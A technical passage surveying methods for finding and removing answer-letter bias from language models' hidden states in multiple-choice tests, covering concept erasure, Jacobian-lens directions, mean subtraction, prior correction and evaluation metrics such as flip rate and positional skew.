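The same paper proves a result that makes the repetition unnecessary. No linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the state if, and only if, all classes have the same mean state. Making the four letter means equal is therefore enough, and this requires removing at most three directions. For the 18 parts of speech it took 17. Projecting out the mean differences from the second method already gives this guarantee for the labels used in the grouping. The paper's own method, also called LEACE, gives the same guarantee with the smallest possible average change to the states. With $\mu$ as the mean state, its formula is

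$$r(h) = h - M^{+} P\, M (h - \mu)$$

The matrix $M$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the letter, and $M^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Estimating the covariances takes one pass over the data.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to estimate the means. The layers after an edit are nonlinear, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a small example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that stronger erasure often requires removing a large subspace, which can make the remaining representation less useful. The guarantee is also too strong for letter bias. If the labels are the correct letters, making the means equal removes all linear information about which letter is correct.

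Removing a probe's direction may also have no effect on the answer. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, trained a probe on Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, to tell true statements from false ones. The probe reached 77% accuracy at layer 10 of 32, but removing its direction never restored a correct answer that a falsehood in the prompt had displaced. Removing a direction tied to the false word, taken from layers 19 to 29, restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 cases. The difference in layers may explain part of the gap.

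### Jacobian-lens directions

Davide and Collovà obtained the successful direction with the Jacobian lens, a method from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It extends the first method to the middle layers by estimating what the remaining layers do to a hidden state. If one changes the state slightly at layer $\ell$, the final states at that token and at later tokens change too. For small changes the relation is roughly linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over tokens and over 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary training text:

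$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The direction for the letter A at layer $\ell$ is then $v_A = J_\ell^{\top} w_A$. A small push in this direction most increases the model's average tendency across contexts to write "A", now or later. The four letter vectors aren't perpendicular, so one subtracts their mean from each and orthonormalises the results as before.

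Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the plain output rows. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two versions agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, and that the lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

The directions for four letters can be computed without a full lens, which contains one large matrix per layer. Each $v_j$ is the average gradient of the score $w_j \cdot h_{\text{final}}$, so four backward passes per text are enough. The text sample can also be small. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fitted a lens for most layers of Qwen3-8B on 24 texts of at most 128 tokens each.

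There is good evidence that lens directions affect what models write. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held about 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for another item's brought that item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) removed the lens direction of the answer token and found that a Qwen model kept 53% of its correct answers, while removing an unrelated word's direction changed none. The lens directions for answer letters should therefore affect the model's answer too.

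Averaging over ordinary text has a drawback here because "A" is also an English word. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that small models may have favoured the label A because the word often starts a sentence. When both "A" and "I" appeared as labels, those models favoured "I" instead. The lens direction for A, like its output row, is the same for the label and the word.

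One could instead average the Jacobian over multiple-choice prompts, using only the answer position. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) computed the Jacobian of the answer logits for individual questions and measured how the hidden states moved when the prompt changed. When the options were reordered, 10.1% of the movement fell within the subspace that determines the answer, compared with 2.2% for rewording and changes to the image. Most of the movement from reordering was therefore outside that subspace.

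### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data needed | Cost | Directions for four letters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-matrix rows | None | Negligible | 3 | Misses letter information in earlier layers |
| Mean differences, by correct letter | Balanced orderings, answer key | One run per prompt | Up to 3 | Noisy where the model is inaccurate |
| Mean differences, by chosen letter | Balanced orderings | One run per prompt | Up to 3 | Uncertain questions collect under the favoured letter |
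| Principal components, forced letter | Questions with forcing prompts | Four runs per question | Chosen by the experimenter | May encode the instruction |
| Iterative null-space projection | States with letter labels | A new probe each round | Grows with each round | Removes much besides the letter |
| LEACE | States with letter labels | One pass over the states | Up to 3 | Non-linear traces can remain |
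| Jacobian lens | Ordinary text | Four backward passes per text | 3 | Treats "A" the word and "A" the label alike |

For an edit in the last few layers, the output rows are a sensible starting point because they require no extra computation and the lens adds little there. In the middle layers, mean differences from balanced orderings are the most direct estimate, and the lens is a useful check because it uses none of the same data. If the subspaces from these two methods barely overlap, at least one is probably capturing something other than the letter the model is about to write.

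### Checking that a direction encodes the letter

When there are fewer states than dimensions, separating the letters on the estimation data is not evidence that the directions carry letter identity. A linear probe with 4,000 dimensions can almost always fit 1,000 states perfectly, even with random labels. The directions have to separate the letters on new questions, and all orderings of a question must go together in either the estimation data or the test data. *StateSwap* (2026), which compared hidden states under two framings of multiple-choice questions, also repeated its analysis with shuffled framing labels to measure how much separation arises by chance. Shuffling the letter labels would allow the same check here.

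A second check replaces A, B, C and D with 1, 2, 3 and 4. A direction that also separates the digits at least partly encodes position in the list, while one that stops working is specific to the letters. The result can differ between models. Wong and colleagues extracted principal components from the hidden states at the option labels, then shuffled the labels. The arrangement of the states changed substantially in Qwen3 8B but mostly followed the order of the list in Llama 3.2 3B.

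Directions should also work on another dataset, since a direction that works only on MMLU may encode something about MMLU's questions rather than letter identity. Simple estimates seem to transfer better. Jang and colleagues based their readout on class means because tuned probes transferred less well between reply formats.

The usual control removes a random subspace of equal rank. *LEACE* reports that in LLaMA 7B, erasing part-of-speech information at every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. But this is a weak control, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average less than 0.1% of the variance, so removing almost any direction the model uses will have a larger effect. Jang and colleagues added a stricter control by removing the directions of greatest overall variation. Removing either these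 or random directions did not restore their readout under new instructions, while removing the estimated subspace raised its score on negated questions from 0.650 to 0.802, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The hardest test of a letter direction is to compare it with directions from other questions that have the same correct letter. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) computed internal corrections for prompts on which a model had failed, and tested them under all four rotations of the options. A prompt's own correction repaired 16 of 37 cases. Corrections from other questions repaired 10 of 148 cases when the correct letter was the same and 4 of 148 when it was different. Random directions repaired none. Sharing a letter seems to help a little, but most of a correction's effect was specific to its question.

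## Taking the letter directions out of the hidden state

Let $U$ be the matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the letter subspace at a given layer, usually three vectors for four options. For a hidden state $h$ at the answer position, $UU^\top h$ is the part that lies in that subspace. The possible edits differ in how much of this part they remove and in whether they remove the same amount on every question.

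### The operations

Full projection removes the whole part:

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

Afterwards, every question's state has a component of zero along every letter direction. Partial projection removes only a fraction $s$, between 0 and 1:

$$h' = h - s\,UU^\top h$$

Mean subtraction removes the same vector from every question. One first averages the hidden state over many questions in balanced orderings, which gives the mean state $m$, and then subtracts the part of $m$ that lies in the letter subspace:

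$$h' = h - UU^\top m$$

Because the orderings are balanced, any lean in this average towards one letter is letter bias. This edit keeps the differences between questions along the letter directions, whereas full projection erases them.

A variant of full projection puts a fixed value back in place of what it removed. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, used it to remove information about race, gender and age from the internal representations of models that match images with text. With $n$ as a neutral mean, the edit is

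$$h' = h - UU^\top h + UU^\top n$$

They computed $n$ from the images whose race, gender or age a classifier was least sure about. The added part is identical for every image, so it can't bring back information that distinguishes one image from another. It is meant to keep the edited state within the range the rest of the model normally receives. Putting the neutral mean back raised three models' accuracy at naming the occupation shown in a photo by 0.25, 0.6 and 1.3 points, and barely changed the measured bias. The standard deviations were around half a point, so the smaller gains could be noise.

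For letters, the mean over balanced orderings would be a bad choice for $n$ because it contains the letter bias. Applying the full projection and then adding back $UU^\top m$ would keep the bias and delete the answer, which is the opposite of what mean subtraction does.

### What each edit does after the last layer

The effect of these edits is easiest to derive after the last layer, where each letter's logit is the dot product of the hidden state $h$ with that letter's row of the output matrix. (The final normalisation complicates this slightly, as discussed below.) As before, let $d_j$ be letter $j$'s row minus the mean of the four letters' rows. Then $d_j \cdot h = z_j - \bar z$, the amount by which letter $j$'s logit exceeds the mean of the four, and these four amounts determine the letter probabilities.

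If $U$ spans the vectors $d_j$, projecting $d_j$ onto the letter subspace leaves it unchanged. Full projection then gives

$$d_j \cdot h' = d_j \cdot h - d_j \cdot UU^\top h = d_j \cdot h - d_j \cdot h = 0$$

for every letter. All four logits are equal, and the model's answer is gone along with its bias. A program that picks the first of several equal scores would now answer A on every question, or rounding errors would decide.

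Partial projection gives $(1-s)(z_j - \bar z)$, which shrinks all the gaps between letters by the same factor. The probabilities become more even but the ranking stays the same, so at this depth no value of $s$ below 1 can change an answer. An experimenter who looked only at average letter probabilities would see the bias shrink, even though accuracy had not changed.

Mean subtraction gives

$$d_j \cdot h' = (z_j - \bar z) - d_j \cdot m$$

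The offset $d_j \cdot m$ is letter $j$'s average lead over the mean logit across the balanced orderings. It doesn't depend on the question.

Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D the logits 2.0, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5 on some question, and its mean offsets are 0.6, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5. The edits then produce these probabilities:

| Edit after the last layer | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
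| None | 0.449 | 0.301 | 0.150 | 0.100 | A |
| Partial projection, $s = 0.5$ | 0.349 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 0.165 | A |
| Full projection | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | Tie |
| Full projection, $m$ added back | 0.419 | 0.254 | 0.188 | 0.139 | A, on every question |
| Mean subtraction | 0.284 | 0.314 | 0.211 | 0.191 | B |

Mean subtraction changes the logits to 1.4, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.0, which moves the answer from A to B. The edit uses no new information about the question, so it would put B ahead of A on any question where A had led by less than 0.5, whether or not B was correct. B's probability rises only from 0.301 to 0.314. Most of the probability that A loses goes to C and D, because the model's bias had lowered their logits the most.

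### Prior correction and PriDe

Prior correction does nearly the same thing without touching the hidden state. The best-known version is PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", which Zheng and colleagues proposed alongside their measurements of letter bias. It assumes that the probability a model gives to letter $j$ is a product of two factors, one for the letter and one for the option shown under it. For question $q$ in ordering $\pi$, with $o$ as the option under letter $j$:

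$$P_{\text{obs}}(j \mid q, \pi) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{prior}}(j \mid q)\, P_{\text{content}}(o \mid q)$$

Here $Z$ makes the four probabilities sum to 1. The model's belief about an option must not depend on where the option stands, and its preference for a letter must not depend on how the options are arranged. If both assumptions hold, one can take logarithms and average over the four rotations. Each option appears once under each letter, so the content terms add up to the same constant for every letter and drop out:

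$$P_{\text{prior}}(j \mid q) = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{\pi} \log P_{\text{obs}}(j \mid q, \pi)\right)$$

This requires no answer key, but it takes four runs of the model per question. To save computation, PriDe does it only for a small random sample of the test questions, for example 5%. It averages their priors into one global prior and divides the letter probabilities of every remaining question by it:

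$$P_{\text{debiased}}(j \mid q) \propto \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(j \mid q)}{\bar P_{\text{prior}}(j)}$$

For the sampled questions, which already have all four rotations, the method instead averages each option's probability over the rotations. With a 5% sample, the procedure takes an average of 1.15 runs per question. Zheng and colleagues could not get probabilities from GPT-3.5-turbo, so they estimated them from 100 sampled answers per prompt.

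The logarithm of a letter's probability is its logit minus a term that all four letters share. PriDe's prior for one question is therefore the softmax of that question's average letter logits. If $m$ were the average over that question's rotations alone, mean subtraction and division by the prior would give the same results. In the example, offsets of 0.6, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5 correspond to a prior of 0.419, 0.254, 0.188 and 0.139. Dividing the original probabilities by this prior gives the last row of the table.

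The two methods give slightly different corrections when they average over many questions, because mean subtraction averages logits while PriDe averages probabilities. Suppose a two-option model has no letter preference on one question and favors A by 2 logits on another. Mean subtraction would correct both by 1 logit and PriDe by about 0.8. The gap is smaller when the bias is similar across questions.

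Both methods also depend on the questions used for the estimate. Zheng and colleagues found that the prior was stable whether they used 2% or 20% of the test questions, but that applying it to a very different subject area could slightly lower accuracy. They recommend estimating the prior again when the questions change, and the same advice applies to $m$.

Ok and colleagues also tested a simpler prior, the mean probability of each letter, and a weaker correction that divides by $P_{\text{prior}}^{\alpha}$ instead of $P_{\text{prior}}$. This corresponds to multiplying the vector subtracted from the hidden state by $\alpha$, which gives $h' = h - \alpha\,UU^\top m$. Unlike partial projection, this partial subtraction can change answers.

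### The scale of the final normalisation

In most current open models, the final normalisation divides the state by a measure of its size, $r(h)$. If the edit comes before this step, and $d_j$ includes the learned gains, letter $j$'s lead over the mean logit becomes

$$\frac{d_j \cdot h - d_j \cdot m}{r(h')}$$

The divisor is the same for all four letters, so it affects how confident the model is but not which letter comes first. The numerator determines the order, and dividing it by the original size $r(h)$ shows that the edit subtracts $d_j \cdot m / r(h)$ from letter $j$'s original logit. Because this offset depends on $r(h)$, questions with larger states get a smaller correction. If a state were 25% larger than the average one in the example, the correction to A's lead over B would shrink from 0.5 to 0.4, and the two letters would tie. Making the edit after the normalisation, with $m$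 averaged there as well, avoids this.

Removing part of a state also makes the rest count for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived how the logit of the correct next token changes when one removes a component's output. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation scales before and after, and $\Delta$ is the change in the component's own contribution, then

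$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta$$

When the scale falls, the first term enlarges the existing logit. For one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, setting the output to zero lowered the scale on every token where the head had mattered most. Full projection always lowers the scale in models that divide by the state's root-mean-square size, because removing a perpendicular part of a vector shortens it. When the four letters are tied, a lower scale does not affect the choice among them. But it can change how likely the letters are compared with all other tokens, so an evaluator who reports the probability of "A" among all tokens may see an effect unrelated to letter bias.

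### When an earlier edit could beat an output correction

After the last layer, mean subtraction has no practical advantage over dividing the probabilities, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. In a middle layer it might, because the remaining layers still run on the edited state. For a small edit, the gap between A and B changes by approximately

$$\Delta(z_A - z_B) \approx -\,g \cdot UU^\top m$$

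where $g$ is the gradient of the gap with respect to the hidden state at the edited layer. After the last layer, $g$ equals $w_A - w_B$ on every question (normalisation aside). In earlier layers it varies between questions, so subtracting the same vector everywhere can move the letters by different amounts.

An invented example with two letters shows how this could help. Suppose an attention head raises each letter's logit by four times the share of attention it gives that letter, and letter bias adds 1 to A's attention score before the softmax. On a close question, the content gives B a lead of 0.4 in attention score. The bias turns this into a lead of 0.6 for A, and A's logit ends up 1.17 higher than B's. On an easy question, the content gives B a lead of 4. The bias reduces it to 3, but B's logit still ends up 3.62 higher than A's.

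The bias therefore distorts the close question far more than the easy one, and no single offset corrects both. Averaged over the two questions in both orders, A leads by 0.98 logits. Subtracting that at the output leaves A ahead by 0.19 on the close question. Mean subtraction before the head could remove the extra 1 from the attention score, and B would then win by 0.79.

An experimenter can check whether an edit differs from prior correction by recording how much it changes each letter's logit on each question. If each letter's change is nearly the same on every question, the edit has essentially the same effect as prior correction. Variation across questions means the edit does something else, though not necessarily something better.

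Full projection could help in a different way if it is applied before the model binds its chosen option to a letter, because removing the letter directions at that depth might leave the choice intact. An output correction can't separate the choice from the letter, because at the output the choice exists only as a letter. It is unclear whether there would be any letter bias to remove at the earlier depth.

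Later layers may also undo part of an edit. When Rushing and Nanda removed the output of single attention heads, later components often compensated for some of the loss. For example, if a head added 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowered the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model restored 0.3. The compensation varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Changes in the normalisation scale explained perhaps 30% of it, and neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components have written explained another part. These experiments used ordinary text and whole heads, so the effect may differ in size for letter directions. But the same processes could restore some of the bias that an edit removes, and more of it on some questions than others.

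### Choosing the layer

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the depth at which directions start to act on letters. They asked four open models to judge whether behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given context. To get a direction, for example from "taboo" towards "expected", they took pairs of matched contexts, such as an engineer and a chef cooking on a boat, and averaged the differences between their hidden states at the answer position. They then reassigned the letters and added the same direction again. It should favour whichever letter now meant "expected" if it encoded the judgment, but still favour C if it encoded the letter.

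About three quarters of the way through the models, the direction mostly favoured the old letter, and this held on average for all five reassignments. When the researchers gave the directions equal length at every layer, the effect grew until 75% depth and then shrank. Adding the direction changed the difference in probability between the two old letters by 0.065 at half depth, 0.130 at 62.5%, 0.215 at 75% and 0.160 at 87.5%. At half depth, the direction still followed the meaning slightly more than the letter, so just past the middle of these models seems the most interesting place to try an edit that should remove letters and keep content. However, Qwen2.5 7B followed the meaning more than the letter in a test that also varied the labels and their order, and on a second set of social judgments the directions followed the meaning overall.

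Gao and colleagues also looked for the part of the steering direction that produced the letter effect. They computed the gradients of the differences between letter logits at the three-quarter layer and kept at most 16 directions, enough to capture at least 90% of the gradients' squared length. The part of the steering direction in the subspace spanned by these directions accounted for 15.4% of its squared length but 96.3% of its effect on the old letters. The rest accounted for 1.0% of the effect.

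A small subspace can thus carry almost all the influence on the letters, which is encouraging for precise editing. But removing that subspace from the steering direction did not make the rest of the direction follow the meaning any better. At that depth, the judgment may have influenced the answer almost entirely through the letters. If so, full projection there could do much the same damage as after the last layer. This is only a reason for caution, because the experiment added directions instead of removing them.

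The gradients also predicted the effects of the edits fairly well, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.96, so the approximation in the previous section should be reasonable for moderate edits at this depth. Whether such an edit goes beyond prior correction depends on how much the gradients differ between questions.

### Choosing the tokens

An edit should act on the same kind of token that the directions and the mean came from. When Gao and colleagues took their direction from the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, its effect on the old letters at the answer position fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Rescaling it to the original direction's length did not help, and neither did adding it at the token it came from.

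Even a well-estimated edit at one token can miss information that other tokens hold. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) studied 22 open models to see how a model's answer to one yes/no question affects its answer to another, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is a game. Armstrong fixed the first answer as Yes or No and measured how far the second shifted. The direction to remove was the average difference between the hidden states at the first answer's token when that answer was Yes and when it was No. This direction encoded the model's own earlier answer instead of an option letter, and the edit was made at that answer's token instead of the last token of the prompt.

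Removing the direction at that token in one layer left between 0.16 and 0.88 of the shift, depending on the model. Removing it at every token across a band of layers left at most 0.15 in the 19 instruction-tuned models, while removing a random direction in the same way left at least 0.75. By the layer of the single edit, later tokens had already picked up part of the earlier answer. The two edits differed in both the number of tokens and the number of layers, so we can't tell from them how much each mattered. Armstrong also chose the single layer because its directions best predicted the shift, but another layer might have been better for removing it.

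With letter bias, the leak would run in the opposite direction, because attention can bring letter information from the option labels and line breaks back to the answer position after the edit. Repeating the edit at the answer position over several layers would limit this. With full projection, the repeated edits have to stop before the layers that bring in the chosen letter. Otherwise the letters tie, as they do when the projection is applied at the end.

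When subtracting means at several layers, one has to estimate each layer's mean with the earlier edits already in place. Each layer adds to a running sum, so most of the bias present at layer 20 is still there at layer 21. Subtracting both layers' means, as measured in the unedited model, would remove the same bias twice.

Editing every token seems riskier. At the option labels, the letter directions distinguish A from B, and the model needs that information to match each option to its letter. In Armstrong's experiments, editing all tokens also multiplied the perplexity of Gemma 2 27B on ordinary text by 15 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text) and lowered its MMLU accuracy by 23 points. Most of the damage came from editing the first token of the prompt, which many attention heads attend to by default. When Armstrong left that token unedited, perplexity rose by only 10%.

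Even when the edit skipped the first token, it still damaged other models. Qwen3 1.7B kept the same answer on only 60% of questions asked on their own, and Qwen3 4B on only 66%. The direction for the earlier answer also carried part of these models' general tendency to say yes or no. Letter directions could overlap with the current answer in the same way, which is a good reason to start by subtracting the mean only at the answer position.

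### Choosing the strength

After the last layer, subtracting the full mean offset removes the average bias exactly, and subtracting more creates a bias against the letters the model used to favour. In a middle layer, the remaining layers may amplify the edit or compensate for it, so one has to find the best multiple of $UU^\top m$ by testing.

Stronger edits don't reliably work better. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) added directions at the answer position of Llama 3.1 8B, in layers 10, 12 and 14, to make the model give in to misleading cues. Doubling or tripling the strength never increased the effect, and tripling it lowered accuracy at every layer. Weaker edits aren't necessarily a good compromise either. In Armstrong's tests, reducing the strength to 0.75 or 0.5, or using fewer layers, mostly led to less damage but also less removal.

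The number of directions in $U$ also controls the strength of the edit. Zhao and colleagues tested its effect by training probes on image representations after removing directions related to race. Removing one direction left a probe's accuracy at predicting race unchanged at 71%. Removing five lowered it to 27% and left the accuracy for gender at 95%. Removing ten lowered the accuracy for race to 19%, close to the 14% expected by chance, but also lowered the accuracy for gender to 68%. The later directions evidently carried other information too. Four letters give at most three independent mean differences, so three directions is a natural limit unless there is a reason to remove more.

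The layer and strength also have to be chosen on questions that aren't in the final test. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does this for an edit that makes a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion. It tries each layer with a range of positive and negative strengths on a separate development set, keeps the best combination, and applies the edit once, at the last token of the prompt. Trying both signs avoids assuming which way the later layers will respond.

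For letter bias, the development questions should appear in balanced orderings. In a benchmark's original order, an edit could score better just by moving answers towards the letters that are most often correct. Searching over many settings can also make an edit look better than it is. With 32 layers and five strengths, there are 160 combinations, and accuracy on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points when the model gets half of them right. Settings tested on the same questions share some of this error, but the best of the 160 scores will still tend to be too high. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) acknowledges that its own results are the best scores over a grid of layers and strengths and may exceed what one setting fixed in advance would achieve. Gao and colleagues instead fixed the layer nearest three-quarters depth and a strength of 0.8 for their main tests before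 they reassigned any letters.

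## Telling better answers from moved probability

Suppose an edit to the hidden state raises a model's accuracy on a benchmark by nine points. The edit may have let the model use knowledge that its letter bias was masking, or it may only have moved answers away from a letter that happened to be correct less often than the others. Both effects can produce the same gain, so an evaluator needs a test that can distinguish them.

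### Three explanations for a change in score

Suppose a model takes a test of 200 questions with four options each. It can answer 80 of them correctly and picks A on the other 120, whatever the options are. If the answer key is balanced, A is correct on 30 of those 120, so the model scores 110 out of 200, or 55%.

Now suppose an edit removes the bias completely, but the model has no information about the answers to the 120 questions. It guesses at random and gets 30 of them right on average, so its expected score is still 55%. Guessing gives the score a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so a single run could easily show a small gain or loss by chance.

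If A is correct on only 10% of the 120 questions, the model gets 12 of them right before the edit and scores 46%. Blind guessing after the edit raises the score to 55% without using any knowledge. If A is correct on 40% of the 120, the biased model scores 64%, and removing its bias lowers the score by nine points.

In the last case the key is balanced again, but the model has partial knowledge of the 120 questions, enough to get 40% of them right when its letter bias doesn't decide the answer. Removing the bias raises the score from 55% to 64%. Only this gain is a real improvement, and it comes from knowledge the model already had before the edit.

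| Situation | Before, one order (%) | After, one order (%) | Before, mean of four rotations (%) | After, mean of four rotations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced key, no knowledge of the 120 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| A correct on 10% of the 120, no knowledge | 46 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Balanced key, hidden partial knowledge | 55 | 64 | 55 | 64 |

The last two columns show why a claimed gain has to hold in balanced orderings. Over four rotations, each correct option is labeled A exactly once, so a model that always answers A is right a quarter of the time regardless of the original answer key. The spurious gain in the second row therefore disappears, while the real gain in the third row stays at nine points.

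### Bias with and without knowledge behind it

Two versions of one small model show the difference between having hidden knowledge and having none. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) simulated storing the weights of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B in fewer bits, which saves memory but damages the models. They gave each version 1,200 questions from four benchmarks, with the answer options in eight balanced orders.

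With 4-bit weights, the smaller model strongly favoured some letters and got 35.1% of the questions right. Averaging each option's probability over four rotations of the options raised accuracy to 47.8%. One question asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The model answered A in all four rotations, so it was right only once. But the correct option, "flashlights and extra batteries", had an average probability of 0.38, against 0.24 for the runner-up. The model favoured the right content, but too weakly to overcome its bias toward A.

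With 3-bit weights, the model preferred certain letters even more strongly, but its accuracy was 25.4% with a single answer order and 26.0% after averaging over orders. It had almost no knowledge left for averaging to reveal, so a strong letter bias does not mean that removing it will improve accuracy.

Averaging the unedited model's answers over rotations also provides a baseline for judging an edit. Averaging largely cancels a fixed letter preference, so an edit that only removes such a preference should gain little when both models' answers are averaged. If a clear gain remains, the edit has probably changed how the model rates the content.

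Khan and colleagues found that rounding the smaller model's weights to 6 bits unexpectedly raised its accuracy by 1.8 points on single answer orders, although rounding should only do harm. After averaging over four rotations of the answer options, the gain was 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 2.3. The rounded model also spread its answers more evenly over the letters, so they suggest that rounding may have shifted the letter preference instead of making the model better at choosing answers by their content. They didn't test this explanation, and it fits the larger model less well, because averaging only reduced that model's gain from 0.9 to 0.8 points.

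### Flip rate and positional skew

An evaluator also wants to know what kind of bias an edit has removed. A common summary is how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters, pooled over all questions and orderings. Ok and colleagues measure this with the pooled SD, the standard deviation across letters of each letter's share of the answers. They show that with balanced orderings it is exactly the product of two quantities:

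$$\text{pooled SD} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

Here the positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among flipping questions, meaning those whose chosen content changes with the order. To see why the identity holds, take a question on which the model always chooses the same content. Over four rotations, that content stands once under each letter, so the question adds one answer to every letter and can't make the shares uneven. Only flipping questions can. If $F$ is the flip rate, $f_j$ is letter $j$'s share of all answers and $g_j$ is its share of the answers to flipping questions, then

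$$f_j - \tfrac{1}{4} = F\left(g_j - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

and taking the standard deviation of both sides gives the identity.

In the 200-question example, the 120 unknown questions flip, so the flip rate is 0.6. Their answers are all A, which gives a positional skew of 0.433 and a pooled SD of 0.26. Calculating the SD directly from all 200 answers also gives 0.26, because A receives 70% of them and the other letters 10% each.

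Very different models can have the same pooled SD. Suppose one model flips on 60% of questions, and on those it answers A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time. A second model flips on only 12% of questions but always answers A on those. Both answer A 34% of the time overall, and both have a pooled SD of 0.052, yet reordering the options changes five times as many answers in the first model as in the second. Ok and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, had nearly the same pooled SD as Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, although their flip rates and skews were at opposite extremes.

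Across the 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell steadily as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), while the skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33). Questions tended to flip when the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. When a flipping question was compared with a stable one, the flipping question had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. The skew instead followed the model's letter preference, as estimated on separate questions.

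Part of the link between flip rate and accuracy follows from arithmetic. A question whose answer flips has at least one wrong answer in four rotations, so a model with 90% accuracy can flip on at most 40% of questions. But the correlation was still strong (−0.88) among four-option results with accuracy of 75% or less, where this limit has no effect.

Testing only the four rotations also misses some flips. On the models and benchmarks that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders, the flip rate averaged 0.38 over the rotations and 0.47 over all 24. About one in ten questions that were stable under the rotations flipped under another balanced set of four orders. An evaluator could therefore estimate an edit's mean vector from the rotations and test the edit on a different balanced set.

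### Prior correction against the reversal product

Ok and colleagues then compared two ways of reducing the bias. One was PriDe, the prior correction described earlier. The other was the reversal product, which presents each question with its options in a given order and again in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities of each option's content, and selects the content with the largest product.

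Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C. The logarithm of the product is a sum, so each option receives the preference for its letter plus the preference for the mirrored one. A steady decline in preference from A to D cancels completely. A preference for the outer letters over the inner ones doesn't cancel at all, because A and D are both outer letters. A preference for A alone leaves a weaker preference for both A and D. When the researchers added artificial preferences of these kinds to the models' logits on MMLU, the results matched this arithmetic. On average, about half the spread of the models' own letter preferences remained after the mirroring.

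The comparison covered benchmarks with at least three options. The placement range in the table is the gap between a model's accuracy when every correct option is under the letter where the model scores highest and its accuracy when they are all under the letter where it scores lowest. A rank reversal is a pair of models whose order on a benchmark changes between rotations.

| Measure | No correction | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then reversal product |
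|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement range (points) | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Questions that stop flipping (%) | – | 3.5 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Questions that start flipping (%) | – | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Rank reversals (% of model pairs) | 15.4 | 15.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in stable-wrong questions (points) | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

PriDe removed over 40% of the placement range but added only half a point of accuracy. It typically lowered the positional skew by about a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged, because nearly as many questions started flipping as stopped. We would expect this from subtracting the same offset on every question, since the offset stops some close questions from flipping and makes others start.

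The reversal product removed about a third of all flips but required a second run per question. About two in five of the questions that stopped flipping became stable-wrong, meaning that the model now picked the same wrong content in every ordering. In nine out of ten of these cases, this was the option it had already chosen most often. Accuracy still rose, because the model settled on the right answer for more questions than it settled on a wrong one. The gain was modest because the model had already answered many of those questions correctly in some orderings.

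Both methods lowered the spread of recall across letters, the measure that Zheng and colleagues introduced, from 0.064 to 0.036, so they look identical on that measure. Their flip rates differ clearly, but an evaluator who looked only at flip rates would conclude that PriDe had no effect. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the flip rate, the skew and accuracy together.

All these methods correct the model's output probabilities. Ok and colleagues did not edit any hidden states, so their results can't show what such an edit would achieve. But mean subtraction after the last layer is almost the same operation as PriDe, so their results suggest that it should lower the skew, leave the flip rate about the same and add perhaps half a point of accuracy. If an edit in a middle layer also lowered the flip rate substantially, it would do more than a fixed output correction usually does.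 One would then have to check how many of the newly stable questions were stable-wrong.

### Counting the answers that change

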